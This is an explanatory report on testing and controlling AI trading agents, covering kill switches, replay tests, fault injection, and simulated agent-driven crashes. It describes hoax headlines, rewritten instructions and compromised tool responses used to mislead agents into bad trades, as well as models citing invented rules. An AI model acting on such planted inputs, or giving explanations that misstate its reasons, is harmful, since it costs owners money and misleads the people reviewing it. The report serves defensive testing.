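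Someone then asked for four units of the cryptocurrency SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought about $300 of its token and checked its balance only afterwards. It mistook the full balance of 52 million tokens for the new purchase and sent all of it. This was more than 800 times what it had just bought, and nobody could reverse the transfer.

Estimates of the loss differ mainly because the token's price changed. According to ITC.ua's *Криптовалютний ШІ-агент помилково подарував жебраку $442 000 замість $350 у токенах Lobstar*, the tokens were worth about $250,000 when the agent sent them and about $442,000 after the story spread. The recipient sold them within about 15 minutes but received about $40,000 because the market was thin. It is also unclear how much the agent meant to give. ForkLog reports that the agent later said it had meant to send $4, but a purchase of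 about $300 fits the request better.

Pash's detailed explanation is his own interpretation. ITC.ua mentions another theory, from a user who suggested that the agent had mistaken millions of tokens for thousands. In either case, a $500 transfer limit enforced by the code that controlled the wallet would have stopped the payment. According to Finder, Pash instructed the agent to "make no mistakes", but he describes no such limit, and ITC.ua quotes him advising developers not to give agents guardrails.

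The agent also needed a record that would survive a crash. After any restart, ordinary code should read the balance and recent transactions from the wallet or broker before the agent can trade. Code could also have calculated the size of the purchase by subtracting the earlier balance from the later one.

### Stopping the agent

A kill switch has to work without input from the model. Wang and Saxena measured a delay of more than four minutes for one decision by TradingAgents, a published design in which several models discuss each trade. Knight took on an average of almost $600 million of unwanted positions every four minutes. A model that has treated a false report as true may also conclude that there is no reason to stop.

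Robinhood lets customers disconnect an agent with a tap, but it warns in its overview that agent-driven strategies "may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time". An owner who is asleep can't disconnect the agent, so the code also needs to halt it automatically under certain conditions. These could include a breach of the daily loss limit, a feed that has stopped updating, a balance that doesn't match the agent's record, or more orders in an hour than the owner's instructions could produce.

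A sudden price movement can also be used as a condition to stop trading, but it causes false halts. Wang and Saxena tested one such rule in a simulated market where 400 agents traded the same share. The rule froze new orders for ten minutes if the price fell by more than three standard deviations (a measure of how much it normally varied) within a minute. In a calm hour, the agents' own trades triggered an average of 0.6 halts when the agents followed a DeepSeek model's trading pattern and 2.4 when they followed a Gemini model's. Raising the threshold to five standard deviations reduced these averages to 0.2 and 1.5.

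This halt could block the token sale the owner wants, because the price may reach $1.60 in a sudden fall. Wang and Saxena argue that a halt doesn't trap investors. When the share's true value fell by 8% in their simulation, agents without controls oversold, and their owners ended up 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse off than if they had held. With the halt and a loss limit, the price settled within 0.1% of the new value. However, their market always contains traders who buy when the price is below the true value. A collapsing token may have no such buyers, and a sale of 3,000 tokens in a liquid market barely affects the price. The owner should therefore apply this halt to the arrest instruction but not to the token's protective sale.

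When the agent reaches its loss limit, it should normally stop trading instead of selling everything it holds. In the same simulation, automatic selling at a 3% loss turned 400 of 450 price shocks into a collapse of more than half, because each sale pushed other agents past their limits. One small account wouldn't cause a collapse, but it could still sell everything because of a faulty price.

### When stopping does harm

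Halting the agent can cause a loss if it interrupts a hedge, which is a position that gains value when another one loses it. Suppose the owner holds 3,000 tokens at $2.00 and has also used futures contracts to bet on a fall in the price of 3,000 tokens. Any price change then produces a gain on one position and an equal loss on the other. The agent starts to close both positions but halts after closing the futures, before it sells the tokens. If the price then falls to $1.60, the owner loses $1,200. The owner would have avoided this loss if the agent had halted before the first trade or after the second.

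Borrowing causes similar problems. A short position keeps losing money as the price rises, whether or not the agent is running. If the agent normally adds cash to a margin account when prices fall, halting it may lead the broker to liquidate the holdings. Knight still had its unwanted positions after the router stopped, and its loss depended on the prices it could get for them.

The kill switch therefore has to distinguish orders that add risk from orders that reduce it. Wang and Saxena recommend freezing new orders and cancelling non-essential pending ones. A stop order that protects the owner's tokens is essential, so the switch should leave it in place. After a large overall loss, Wang and colleagues' agent stops opening new positions but can still close existing ones. If the agent has completed only half of a pair of trades, fixed code with its own price limit should either finish the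 pair or reverse the first trade.

A halted state is safe if the owner can leave it alone until morning. In the $20,000 account, which has no borrowing or hedges, the halted agent would have no permission to trade and no open orders placed in response to news. If the exchange offers stop orders, it would still hold the one for the tokens, so that protection would continue without the agent. The code would save the reason for the halt and send it to the owner. Only the owner should be able to restart the agent, after comparing its record with the actual holdings and open orders.

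## Testing the agent before it handles real money

Knight Capital had a $2 million position limit but had not connected it to its order router. One simulated order above the limit would have revealed this before the market opened. An agent's owner can look for such mistakes by first replaying past events, then breaking each data feed on purpose, then running the agent live without letting it trade, and finally letting it trade small sums.

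### Replaying past events and hoaxes

In a replay, the agent receives old headlines and prices in their original order and decides as if they were new. For the arrest instruction, the test should include real arrests of chief executives, hoaxes such as the hijacked AP post, and honest mistakes such as the old United Airlines article. Recorded prices from a real hoax include the price reversal, which was missing from the experiments that added invented news to historical prices.

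Replays are good for comparing versions of an agent, because every version faces the same situations. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*, describe DX Terminal Pro, a service they ran in which 3,505 agents traded customers' cryptocurrency for 21 days. Before launch, they found that the agents cited rules the model had invented, such as "Rule A", in 57% of their decisions to sell. They changed the prompt, compared versions on 3,000 saved situations, and reduced the share to 3%.

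In a test on historical data, the agent must receive only the information available at each simulated moment, which is easy to get wrong. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* tested a rule that bought a share for one day after good earnings news and sold it short after bad news. When the test matched headlines to closing prices by date, the rule appeared to earn 0.32% per trade. When the test withheld each headline until its publication time and traded at the next market opening, the rule lost 0.07%. Most of the difference came from 178 headlines published after the market closed, which the first version traded at prices set before the news came out.

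An agent that looks for a second source needs the same restriction. If it searches today's web during a replay of the AP hoax, it will find articles explaining that the post was false. The owner has to give it an archive of pages saved at the time of the hoax instead.

The model's own memory is harder to remove. *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) asked three models about market events from January 2022 to June 2023. The models averaged 93% accuracy on questions about how prices had responded to particular news. The paper also tested five published agent designs on GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, in two periods with similar market gains, one in 2021 and one in 2024. The agents' returns were 50% to 72% lower in 2024. Memory may not explain the whole drop, because the agents' designers could also have tuned them to the earlier market.

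*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* tested recall more directly by asking GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. It named the right direction 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common one. The correlation between its guesses and the actual moves was 0.69 for 2022. For periods after its training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, which is compatible with no recall. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) found a similarly sharp drop in a measure of recall at an open Llama model's training cutoff.

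A model that rejects the false AP post in a replay may only have recognised it from its training data. The best remedy is to test on events from after the model's training cutoff, but few of these will be hoaxes. The owner can also replay older hoaxes twice, once as published and once with different names, dates and price levels. If the agent rejects only the original version, it is probably remembering the outcome. Programs such as AutoRedTrader, from Liu and colleagues, can generate new false reports that no model has read.

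A replay also leaves out how the agent's own orders move the price. Suppose the 3,000 tokens trade on the automated exchange that held $50,000 when the price was $2.00. If the agent sells when the price reaches $1.60, a simple replay records proceeds of $4,800. On the real exchange, the sale would push the price down and bring in about $4,335. The error is much smaller for the shares. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* estimates the cost of moving the price as the stock's daily volatility multiplied by the square root of the order's fraction of average daily volume. For 100 shares of a stock with 3% daily volatility and an average volume of a million shares a day, that is 0.03%, or about $3 on a $9,000 sale.

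### Breaking each feed on purpose

An agent that passes every replay can still fail when a feed delivers false information or none. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed published test of such faults. It divides a trading agent into four components: market intelligence (news and prices), strategy formulation, the portfolio record, and trade execution. It then disturbs one component at a time and compares the results with an undisturbed run.

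The test was a closed-loop backtest, meaning each simulated trade changed the cash and shares the agent had for its next decision. Each agent began with $5,000 and could trade a technology-heavy set of about 100 large stocks without fees at recorded prices from October 2025. The adaptive agent chose its own tools and steps, while the procedural agent followed a fixed sequence. The table shows their returns for the month.

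| Disturbance | Adaptive agent | Procedural agent |
|---|---|---|
| False news | 11.59% → 5.26% | 5.83%, with no matching clean run |
| False responses from price and news tools | No return reported | Not reported |
| Instructions rewritten to reverse market signals | 7.81% → 0.89% | 0.91% → 0.57% |
| Invented trades added to the saved record | 7.81% → 1.88% | 0.99% → −0.17% |
| False report of current holdings | 7.81% → 9.83% | 0.91% → −61.02% |

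False news cost the adaptive agent more than half of its return, about $317 on $5,000. Yan and colleagues say the procedural agent stayed close to its normal return under false news, but their other tests put that normal return at about 1%, not 5.83%. There was no run on genuine news for comparison, so it is unclear whether false news helped or harmed the procedural agent. The paper also gives only one return for each condition, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

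In the test of false tool responses, a compromised server reported on 22 October that Microsoft had fallen 61% to $200 and Apple 60% to $100. The adaptive agent spent $1,900 on the two stocks. The next day the server reported prices of about $521 and $258, and the agent sold everything. On the third day, it treated nine Apple shares as still in its portfolio and did nothing. The researchers attribute this error to confusion from the rapid price changes. However, according to the published log for that day, a portfolio check suggested that some shares remained, so a wrong account record may have caused the error instead.

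The agent's log shows purchases at $200 and $100 that could not have happened in a real market. A limit order at $200 would have gone unfilled, and a rule to pause whenever a price halves would have stopped the agent before it ordered anything.

The largest loss came from a false report of current holdings. The procedural agent kept reading that it owned a stock, so it kept selling and built up a short position in a rising market. The adaptive agent kept reading that it owned none and kept buying, which increased its return because prices rose. An owner who looked only at returns would have concluded that the fault had improved the adaptive agent.

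Yan and colleagues report no test of the fourth component, trade execution. The owner of the $20,000 account should include it, as in this list of faults:

| Deliberate fault | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| The headline feed goes silent | Halt and notify the owner |
| The same arrest report arrives eight times | Sell once at most |
| A price is four hours old | Ignore it |
| A price arrives as 147 instead of 1.47, or as text | Ignore it and notify the owner |
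| The connection drops after the agent sends an order | Check the broker's records before trying again |
| The broker reports success but gives no order number | Treat the order as unconfirmed |
| The broker shows no shares, but the agent's record shows 100 | Halt and notify the owner |

These tests cover only the faults the owner has thought of, and they don't show how often each one happens.

### Running live without trading

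In the third stage, the agent reads live feeds and makes decisions, but its orders go to a log or to a paper account, where a broker fills them at market prices with pretend money. *AllPath* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes an agent that began trading in a paper account in August 2026. Over about seven and a half weeks, six problems appeared that, according to Zhang and Li, no backtest would have shown.

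In one case, all four of the agent's trading strategies stayed marked as drafts for days. Their stop-losses were inactive, although every screen showed the strategies as normal. In another, the broker's system reported success without giving an order number, and the agent recorded the orders as submitted. It used up five single-use rules on trades that never happened. The owner found both problems by checking manually. Introducing a deliberate fault during testing could have exposed the second problem, but few people would think to test whether a strategy that looks active is switched on.

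A paper account can't show whether a real buyer would have accepted the order. Zhang and Li also warn that people may approve orders differently when their own money is at risk.

The main weakness of this stage is that quiet months contain few triggers. If the chance of a false trigger is p each day, and the days are independent, the chance of n days without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so that is the 95% upper bound on the daily rate. After a clean year of 250 trading days, the bound is 3/250, or 1.2% a day, which amounts to three false triggers a year. After only three clean months, it is about 12 a year.

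For the arrest instruction, even three false triggers a year is far too many. To be right 71% of the time, the agent can have at most 0.4 false triggers for each true one. If a company's chief executive is arrested once in ten years, that allows 0.04 false triggers a year, and it would take 75 years without a false trigger to demonstrate a rate that low.

The owner can gather the evidence faster by having the agent watch other companies. Seventy-five years is 18,750 trading days, and an agent that watches 500 similar companies covers that many company-days in about two months. This evidence is less certain than 75 years of watching one company, because one fault in a feed can affect all 500 companies on the same day. The test also covers only ordinary errors, since a hoaxer may target the one company the owner cares about.

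### Trading with small sums

Real orders test the permissions, fees and broker responses that a paper account may imitate badly. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes a service in which most agents trade in $10,000 paper accounts at live prices, while a small number of positions use real money.

The owner can test the agent without waiting for an arrest or a crash. They can set a temporary trigger just below the current price to make the agent sell 30 tokens, and put an invented headline in a private test feed to make it sell one share. They can then check that the agent sold only once in each test, that its record matches the broker's, and that the kill switch works.

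A small sale doesn't show what price per token a large one would get. On the $50,000 exchange, 30 tokens sold at the $1.60 trigger bring in almost $1.60 each, while 3,000 bring in $1.45 each. The owner should raise the amount in steps and compare the price of each sale with the price expected beforehand.

### What to measure

The owner should measure missed events, false triggers, delay and how much money each false trigger moves together, because improving one can make another worse. The invented results below are for a test with 60 true arrest reports and 60 false ones. Selling the 100 shares on a true report gains $400 after a one-minute delay or $250 after a 12-minute delay, and selling on a false one loses $1,000. The last row compares each agent with an owner who checks every report perfectly.

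| | No check | Filter that blocks all urgent news | Independent second source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real arrests missed | 0 | 60 | 6 |
| False triggers | 42 | 0 | 3 |
| Typical delay | 1 minute | – | 12 minutes |
| Total result | −$18,000 | $0 | +$10,500 |

A filter that rejects all news blocks every hoax, but it also stops the agent from acting on real events, so it is no more useful than having no agent. Wang and Saxena therefore want attack success reported at a fixed false-positive rate, meaning a fixed share of real news wrongly blocked.

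The result also depends on the ratio of false to real reports. If the live feed contained ten false reports for every real one, the agent with a second source would act on 30 false reports for every 54 real ones and lose $16,500. The owner can estimate the actual ratio from the live run without trading. Missed events are harder to count because the log can't contain reports the agent never received, so the list of true events has to come from elsewhere, such as court records.

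The same 3/n bound applies to a replay, so an agent that catches all 60 real arrests could still miss up to 5% of similar ones.

The amount of money the agent moves on each false trigger shows whether the cap works. In the $20,000 account, it should never exceed $2,000. Profit is a poor measure of the agent's safety, and using it to measure skill takes many runs. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, two runs of the same model over the same period ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average.

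### What to record and when to test again

A reviewer needs enough information to reconstruct each decision without asking the model again, since it may answer differently. Barton and colleagues saved the owner's settings, the full prompt, the model's response, the proposed trade, the holdings at the time, the result of each check and the completed transaction. An agent that trades on news should also save the original article, its publication and arrival times, and any second source. The record should give separate times for sending an order and completing it. In Zhang and Li's system, a screen that showed one as the other misled the owner for 17 hours.

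The agent also has to record the reports it rejected, or the owner can't tell why it missed a real event. The model's explanation is useful but not enough to show why it made a decision. Barton and colleagues mention a test that changed the names of tokens but not the market data. Models chose tokens named after animals more often, even when their explanations cited the market data. To detect this kind of error, a reviewer has to change one part of the saved input and run the decision again.

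The agent needs a new test after any change of model, prompt, feed or broker connection, because small changes can have large effects. When Barton and colleagues moved a sentence about trading fees from the eighth paragraph of the prompt to the first, the share of the model's reasoning that mentioned fees rose from 3% to 74%. The same version of the prompt also introduced new targets for how often to trade, so the move may not explain the whole increase. According to *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a summary by the law firm CMS, the EU's markets regulator expects professional trading firms to retest an algorithm after any modification that may alter its behaviour or risk.

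A new model or prompt needs the whole replay and the fault tests. A change of news supplier also needs a live run, because the new supplier's delays and mistakes will differ. A new broker connection needs the execution fault tests and a few small orders.

The count of clean days restarts after a change that could affect the trigger. If the owner switches models after 200 clean days, those days provide little evidence about the new model. But the headlines and prices saved during them can be replayed to test it, provided that its training data ended before they appeared.

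## What happens when many agents watch the same trigger

An agent that passes every test when run alone can still lose money because of other agents. A live headline also reaches other people's agents, and if many of them hold the same shares and react the same way, they all try to sell to the same few buyers.

### How one sale triggers the next

A false report of an arrest could cause a crash in these steps:

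1. Many agents read the same headline, because they get their news from the same few suppliers.
2. They run on the same model or on similar ones, so most of them decide to sell.
3. Their orders reach the market within minutes of each other, and there are too few buyers at the current price.
4. The price falls far enough to trigger stop orders, price-triggered agents and the liquidation of borrowed positions, including those of people who never saw the headline.
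5. These sales lower the price again and trigger more sales.

The last two steps are a cascade. It can continue after the headline has been corrected, but only while each forced sale moves the price past the next threshold.

Suppose five people each hold 3,000 tokens, and their agents sell on the automated exchange that held $50,000 when the price was $2.00. The agents' triggers are 20 cents apart, and nobody else trades.

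| Trigger | Price before the sale | Price after the sale |
|---|---|---|
| $1.60 | $1.60 | $1.30 |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | $1.08 |
| $1.20 | $1.08 | $0.92 |
| $1.00 | $0.92 | $0.78 |
| $0.80 | $0.78 | $0.68 |

The price more than halves without any news about the token. A sixth agent with a trigger at $0.60 would not sell, because each sale lowers the price by fewer cents than the one before. If the exchange held $1,000,000, the first sale would lower the price by less than two cents, and none of the other triggers would fire.

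When triggers are spread evenly, a simple formula shows whether a cascade will grow:

further sales triggered by each sale = fall in price per sale × number of triggers per dollar

With triggers 20 cents apart, there are five per dollar. The first sale on the small exchange lowers the price by 30 cents, which sets off 1.5 more triggers on average. On the large exchange, the first sale sets off about 0.09. A cascade grows while each sale sets off more than one other on average, and dies out when that number falls below one. Arbitrageurs can also stop it by buying before the next agent checks the price. An owner can look up how much an exchange holds, but not where other people have set their triggers.

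### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices, already down more than 4%, fell another 5% to 6% within minutes. They recovered almost as quickly, according to the official summary copied in the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010). CNNMoney (2010) reported that the fall briefly erased $1 trillion in market value.

The official inquiry, the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), found that a fund manager's selling program set off the crash. The program was set to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures on the S&P 500 index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

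This rule created a feedback loop. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, first bought many of the contracts and then began selling them, often to each other. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. The selling program responded to the higher volume by selling faster. For every 1,000 contracts that other traders traded among themselves, it could sell another 90, even though no new long-term buyer had appeared.

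The same fund manager had sold a similar number of contracts within the previous year with much less trouble. The earlier program also took price and time into account, people did some of the trading by hand, and the first 75,000 contracts took five hours to sell, according to The Trade's *Mutual fund algo was 'flash crash' smoking gun*. On 6 May, the program sold about 35,000 in less than 14 minutes. The comparison suggests the rule mattered, but the market was also unusually volatile that day.

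FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., sellers among longer-term investors sold about 80,000 contracts, net, while buyers bought about 50,000. The program's 35,000 contracts exceeded that difference of about 30,000. Prices might still have fallen without the program, because some of the buyers may have bought only because prices had fallen.

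At 2:45:28, the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds. Such pauses are meant to prevent a fall in price from triggering an avalanche of stop orders (IFM, 2011). SEC slides (2010) date the start of the rebound to the pause. The fund manager's program continued to sell until 2:51, but prices rose anyway because buyers had returned. The same selling rule therefore did far less harm when the market had enough buyers.

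A separate crisis in the shares of individual companies began at about 2:45. Many automated traders had stopped trading when their systems detected the sharp price movements, and with so few buyers left, some shares traded for as little as a penny. Each firm had a sensible reason to stop, since its price data might have been wrong. But a kill switch that protects one firm can hurt others if that firm would otherwise have been buying.

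### How three models react to a headline

The traders of 2010 used fixed rules. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena tested whether agents built on language models could cause a similar crash. They first measured how GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash trade. Each model received 108 market situations three times and had to buy, sell or hold. In every situation it owned 300 shares of a large US company. In half of them it read a false, unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts.

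The researchers then replaced that report with four hoaxes that had moved real markets. In 2000, for example, a fake press release about the technology company Emulex cost it $2.2 billion in market value within 16 minutes. The table shows how often each model sold.

| What the model read | Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| False report of an SEC investigation | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Fake Emulex press release (2000) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
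| Hijacked AP post (2013) | At most 2% | 99% | 96% |
| False report of an explosion at the Pentagon (2023) | At most 2% | 99% | 90% |
| Fake Eli Lilly post (2022) | 0% | 25% | 97% |
| No headline, price down 6%, shares already at a loss | 0% | 89% | At most 33% |

When a model sold on the SEC report, it sold all or nearly all of its shares. Luna was more careful with the AP and Pentagon hoaxes and usually answered that the report needed confirmation. But it didn't apply this standard consistently, since the SEC report had no source either.

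Gemini's 96% sell rate for the AP post comes from a version that said "the President" instead of "Barack Obama". With the original name, Gemini sold only 28% of the time, and most of its other answers identified the 2013 hack or called the post a hoax, apparently because its training data covered the event.

### Four hundred agents in one market

Wang and Saxena then put up to 800 simulated agents in a market for a single share worth $100. Each agent managed 300 shares for one investor and traded as often as one of the models had in the same situation. Each agent made a decision every four minutes, the time they had measured for TradingAgents, and the agents took turns instead of all deciding at once.

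Other traders in the simulation buy when the share is below its true value. For each dollar of the gap, they buy 80 shares per second. The price therefore settles roughly where their buying matches the selling:

fall in dollars ≈ shares sold per second ÷ 80

For example, a program that sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes sells 200 per second. The formula gives a fall of $2.50, and the simulated fall was 2.6%. A larger program, designed to resemble the 2010 crash, sells 220,000 shares in five minutes. The formula gives a fall of $9.17, and the simulated fall was 9.2%.

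Without agents, the false SEC report lowered the price by only 0.1%. With 100 DeepSeek agents, it caused a crash, defined as a fall of at least 5%, in 2% of runs. That share rose to 30% with 150 agents and 92% with 200. With 300 or more agents, every run crashed, whichever of the three models the agents followed.

The formula helps explain why so few agents were enough. If 200 agents sold their 60,000 shares steadily over four minutes, the price would fall by about 3%. But each agent sold its whole holding in one order, so several large orders could arrive within seconds of each other. When the researchers split each sale into four orders, 200 agents never caused a crash, but 400 agents still crashed the market in every run. By the same formula, 400 agents would lower the price by about 6% even if they sold steadily.

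The price recovered within minutes, but the investors had already sold. With 400 agents, the investors ended up 5.2% worse off on average than if they had kept their shares. Someone who had shorted the stock before posting the false report would have profited from their sales.

Agents could also make a crash worse without any false news. In the 2010-sized crash, 400 DeepSeek agents increased the fall from 9.2% to 17.3% because they sold once their shares were losing money. When they decided every minute instead of every four minutes, the fall reached 35.9%. Gemini agents increased it only to 10.8%, partly because they bought some of the cheap shares. Luna agents had no effect because they never sold on price alone.

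Some of these results are more certain than others. Each selling rate comes from only nine answers in the same situation. When Wang and Saxena resampled those answers, the fall with 400 DeepSeek agents stayed between 15.8% and 18.1% in most resamples. But for 800 Gemini agents and the smaller selling program, the share of runs that crashed ranged from 0% to 100%.

### Which controls prevented the crash

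The researchers tested four measures on the same agents, which were the automatic ten-minute halt after a sudden fall, a limit that stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3%, confirmation by a second source, and the trading pause that US exchanges use for large stocks. The table shows the average largest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Control | False headline | Smaller selling program | 2010-sized crash |
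|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| No controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Corroboration | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Hard limit | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Automatic halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Automatic halt and hard limit | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The exchange pause never started in the 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents. It starts only if the price stays for 15 seconds at a limit 5% from its average over the last five minutes. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the average fell along with the price. By contrast, the five-second pause of 2010 was designed to stop a chain of stop orders, which may be why it started in time.

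Corroboration stopped the false headline completely, but only because no second source repeated it. When a copied report misled half of the 400 agents, the market still crashed in 88% of runs. When the agents also had the automatic halt and the hard limit, the market crashed in none of the runs.

None of these controls limits how much an agent can sell at once, although order size was a large part of the problem. With the $2,000 cap suggested for the $20,000 account, each simulated agent could sell only 20 shares, and the formula gives a fall of about 0.4% for 400 agents. A cap that protects one owner from a bad trade would also protect the market if most owners used it.

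An owner also needs to set a fixed minimum sale price. If the agent accepts any price within 2% of the best current bid, it will still sell at $80 once other agents have pushed the bid that low. In the arrest example, the owner expects the shares to fall to $86 if the report is true. Selling below $86 would be a mistake even if the news is true, so the code should block such sales. The $86 is only an estimate, but the owner can make it before any headline appears.

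### The designs people copy

Real agents may react alike because they come from similar designs. Of the 15 academic trading systems Wang and Saxena reviewed, 14 read news and 12 used models from the GPT-4 family, according to the papers describing them. One of these systems, TradingAgents, has more than 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. Much of the code has since moved to newer models, but using different models may not make the agents' reactions much more varied. In the simulation, 200 agents using a mixture of the three models crashed the market in 92% of runs, the same rate as with DeepSeek alone.

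Few of the 15 papers describe ways to contain a crash. None includes a halt that works without waiting for the model, and 12 lack at least one of the four abilities assessed: anticipating a crash, reacting quickly, limiting losses and recovering afterwards.

Seven of the systems have published code, which Wang and Saxena audited with the help of Claude Sonnet 5.5. They ran the model three times on each release, used an ordinary program to search for risky patterns, and checked the code themselves where the runs disagreed. The code was rated the same as the paper on 39 of 63 points, better on 21 and worse on three. All three were in QuantAgent, whose code lacks the stop-loss and the risk-monitoring agent that its paper describes. Two other releases, ContestTrade and FinMem, contain safety features that the running program never uses.

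The audit also found that two systems, ContestTrade and FinRobot, run model-written code directly on the owner's computer, so a malicious headline could harm that computer as well as cause a bad trade. In StockAgent, a simulation of many traders, each agent's forum posts reach all the others unfiltered, so one misled agent can mislead the rest.

These findings apply to research prototypes. None of the seven releases can send an order to a broker, so the lack of a hard limit is less surprising than it would be in a finished product. Ten of the 21 improvements also concern tool use and harm to others, and code that cannot place orders looks safer on both. The danger is that someone connects the code to a real account and assumes the limits are there. Claude had also seen the researchers' ratings of the papers, which may have influenced its own ratings.

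### How much the simulation shows about real markets

The simulation shows that a few hundred similar agents can crash a small market, but it doesn't show that enough similar agents exist. Each of the 400 agents holds $30,000 of the same share for its investor, and nearly all of them read the same headline. An investor with $10,000 in the share would have a third of the effect. The market is also thin enough that selling $12 million of shares over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6%.

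The number of agents needed to crash a market rises roughly in proportion to the market's depth. Wang and Saxena found that 1,500 agents crashed a market five times as deep in every run. They point out that this is only about 1% of the agent accounts at Robinhood, but that comparison makes a crash sound more likely than it is, because Robinhood's customers can choose among thousands of shares and many of their agents may have no instruction to sell on bad news. To cause a real crash, 1,500 customers would have to own the same company's shares and let their agents sell all of them at about the same time.

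Real agents also run on different schedules. When each simulated agent made decisions at its own interval of one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs, but 600 still crashed it in 97%. Giving the agents different investing styles, such as long-term saver or day trader, also raised the number needed to cause a crash but did not prevent one.

In real markets, automated traders can buy as the simulated buyers do, and high-frequency traders did so at the start of the 2010 crash. But real traders can stop buying within minutes, as they did then. The simulated buyers never leave, so the simulation may underestimate how far a real price could fall, even though it makes each sale move the price further when the market is volatile.

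### What central banks conclude

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the whole UK financial system, considered this question in spring 2026 and found little evidence that financial firms were using advanced AI for core trading and investment (*Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026). It therefore concluded that adoption did not yet pose a systemic risk. One reason was that firms considered the models too unpredictable for important decisions.

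The committee expected the risk to grow, perhaps quickly, as the technology improved. It also warned that firms might adopt agents without considering the harm to others, such as making markets more prone to sharp movements. Owners of trading agents have the same incentive, because each gains by selling before everyone else, even though their combined selling causes a crash.

The committee based its conclusion on what financial firms were doing, so it is good evidence about banks and investment firms in early 2026 but much weaker evidence about retail customers who connect their own agents.

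Bank officials have since become more concerned. In her June speech *Agents of change*, deputy governor Breeden (2026) urged central banks to adapt quickly. She considered what might happen if agents responded similarly to the same triggers, according to a report carried by Euronext. She cited a survey in which 52% of finance firms said they already used agentic AI, but added that trading firms mostly used it for lower-risk operational tasks. The 52% figure is therefore compatible with the committee's conclusion. According to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026), she also doubted that a person could realistically approve everything agents do.

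In November, committee member Jonathan Hall warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Later that month, the full committee examined what could happen when many agents respond to similar information. It warned that such systems could increase volatility and put pressure on liquidity as their use expands, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Neither warning describes a crash that agents have already caused.

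The Bank is considering market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches for faulty AI models, according to Euronext. Wang and Saxena's results suggest that such a switch should not depend only on how far the price is from its recent average, because agents that sell over several minutes can also lower that average.

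## Who bears the loss, and what the rules require

Suppose every check fails, and the agent sells the 100 shares at $90 on a false report of the chief executive's arrest. The price returns to $100, and the owner is $1,000 worse off. The owner is unlikely to recover the money from the broker, the exchange, the agent's developer, the publisher of the report or the person who invented it. The broker's terms assign the loss to the owner, the exchange has no grounds to cancel the sale, and a hoaxer is hard to find.

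### What the customer has agreed to

Robinhood tells customers who connect their own agents that they "assume all risk" for the agents' trades and that Robinhood is not responsible for the losses. Customers also have to monitor the account themselves. Robinhood says on its product page that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents. Finder reports that about 200,000 customers had opened accounts for agents and that those accounts had produced more than $1.6 billion of trading, an average of about $8,000 per customer.

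Other platforms have similar terms. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* compares their public disclosures:

| Service | What the customer is responsible for |
|---|---|
| Robinhood | All risk from the agent's trades |
| Public | Judging whether a strategy is suitable and checking the instructions |
| SoFi's Composer | The final decision on every trade |
| Coinbase for Agents | Their own trading activity |

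Coinbase's customers can now cap the size of each trade, according to Finder. Such limits make a loss smaller but don't change who pays it. In the arrest example, the owner would still pay the whole loss, but a $2,000 cap would reduce it from $1,000 to $220.

The Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC) covers up to $500,000 per customer if a US brokerage fails and customers' assets are missing. As Finder points out, it doesn't cover an unwanted trade at a solvent brokerage, because that is an investment loss.

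The most detailed terms are in Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, written for employees who tested the company's ready-made agent before its release. The customer version may differ. Testers could set up tasks that ran as often as every minute or in response to market conditions, and they accepted that the resulting trades were "final and binding". Pausing the agent stopped new instructions but did not cancel an order that Robinhood had already received. If the agent had ordered the sale of 100 shares and the tester paused it after ten had sold, the other 90 could still sell unless the tester also canceled the order.

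The testers also agreed not to hold Robinhood liable for quotes or disclosures they missed while the agent traded unattended, even those the law requires a broker to provide. Robinhood excluded liability for investment losses as far as the law allowed. The testers' only remedy was to stop using the agent, unless their ordinary customer agreement gave them another. A complaint typed into the agent's chat did not count as a formal complaint.

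By contrast, Cortex, a separate Robinhood assistant, can fill in an order but cannot place it. Robinhood requires the customer to review the price, quantity and fees and then tap a button. The customer is still responsible for any mistake, but has a chance to see it before placing the order.

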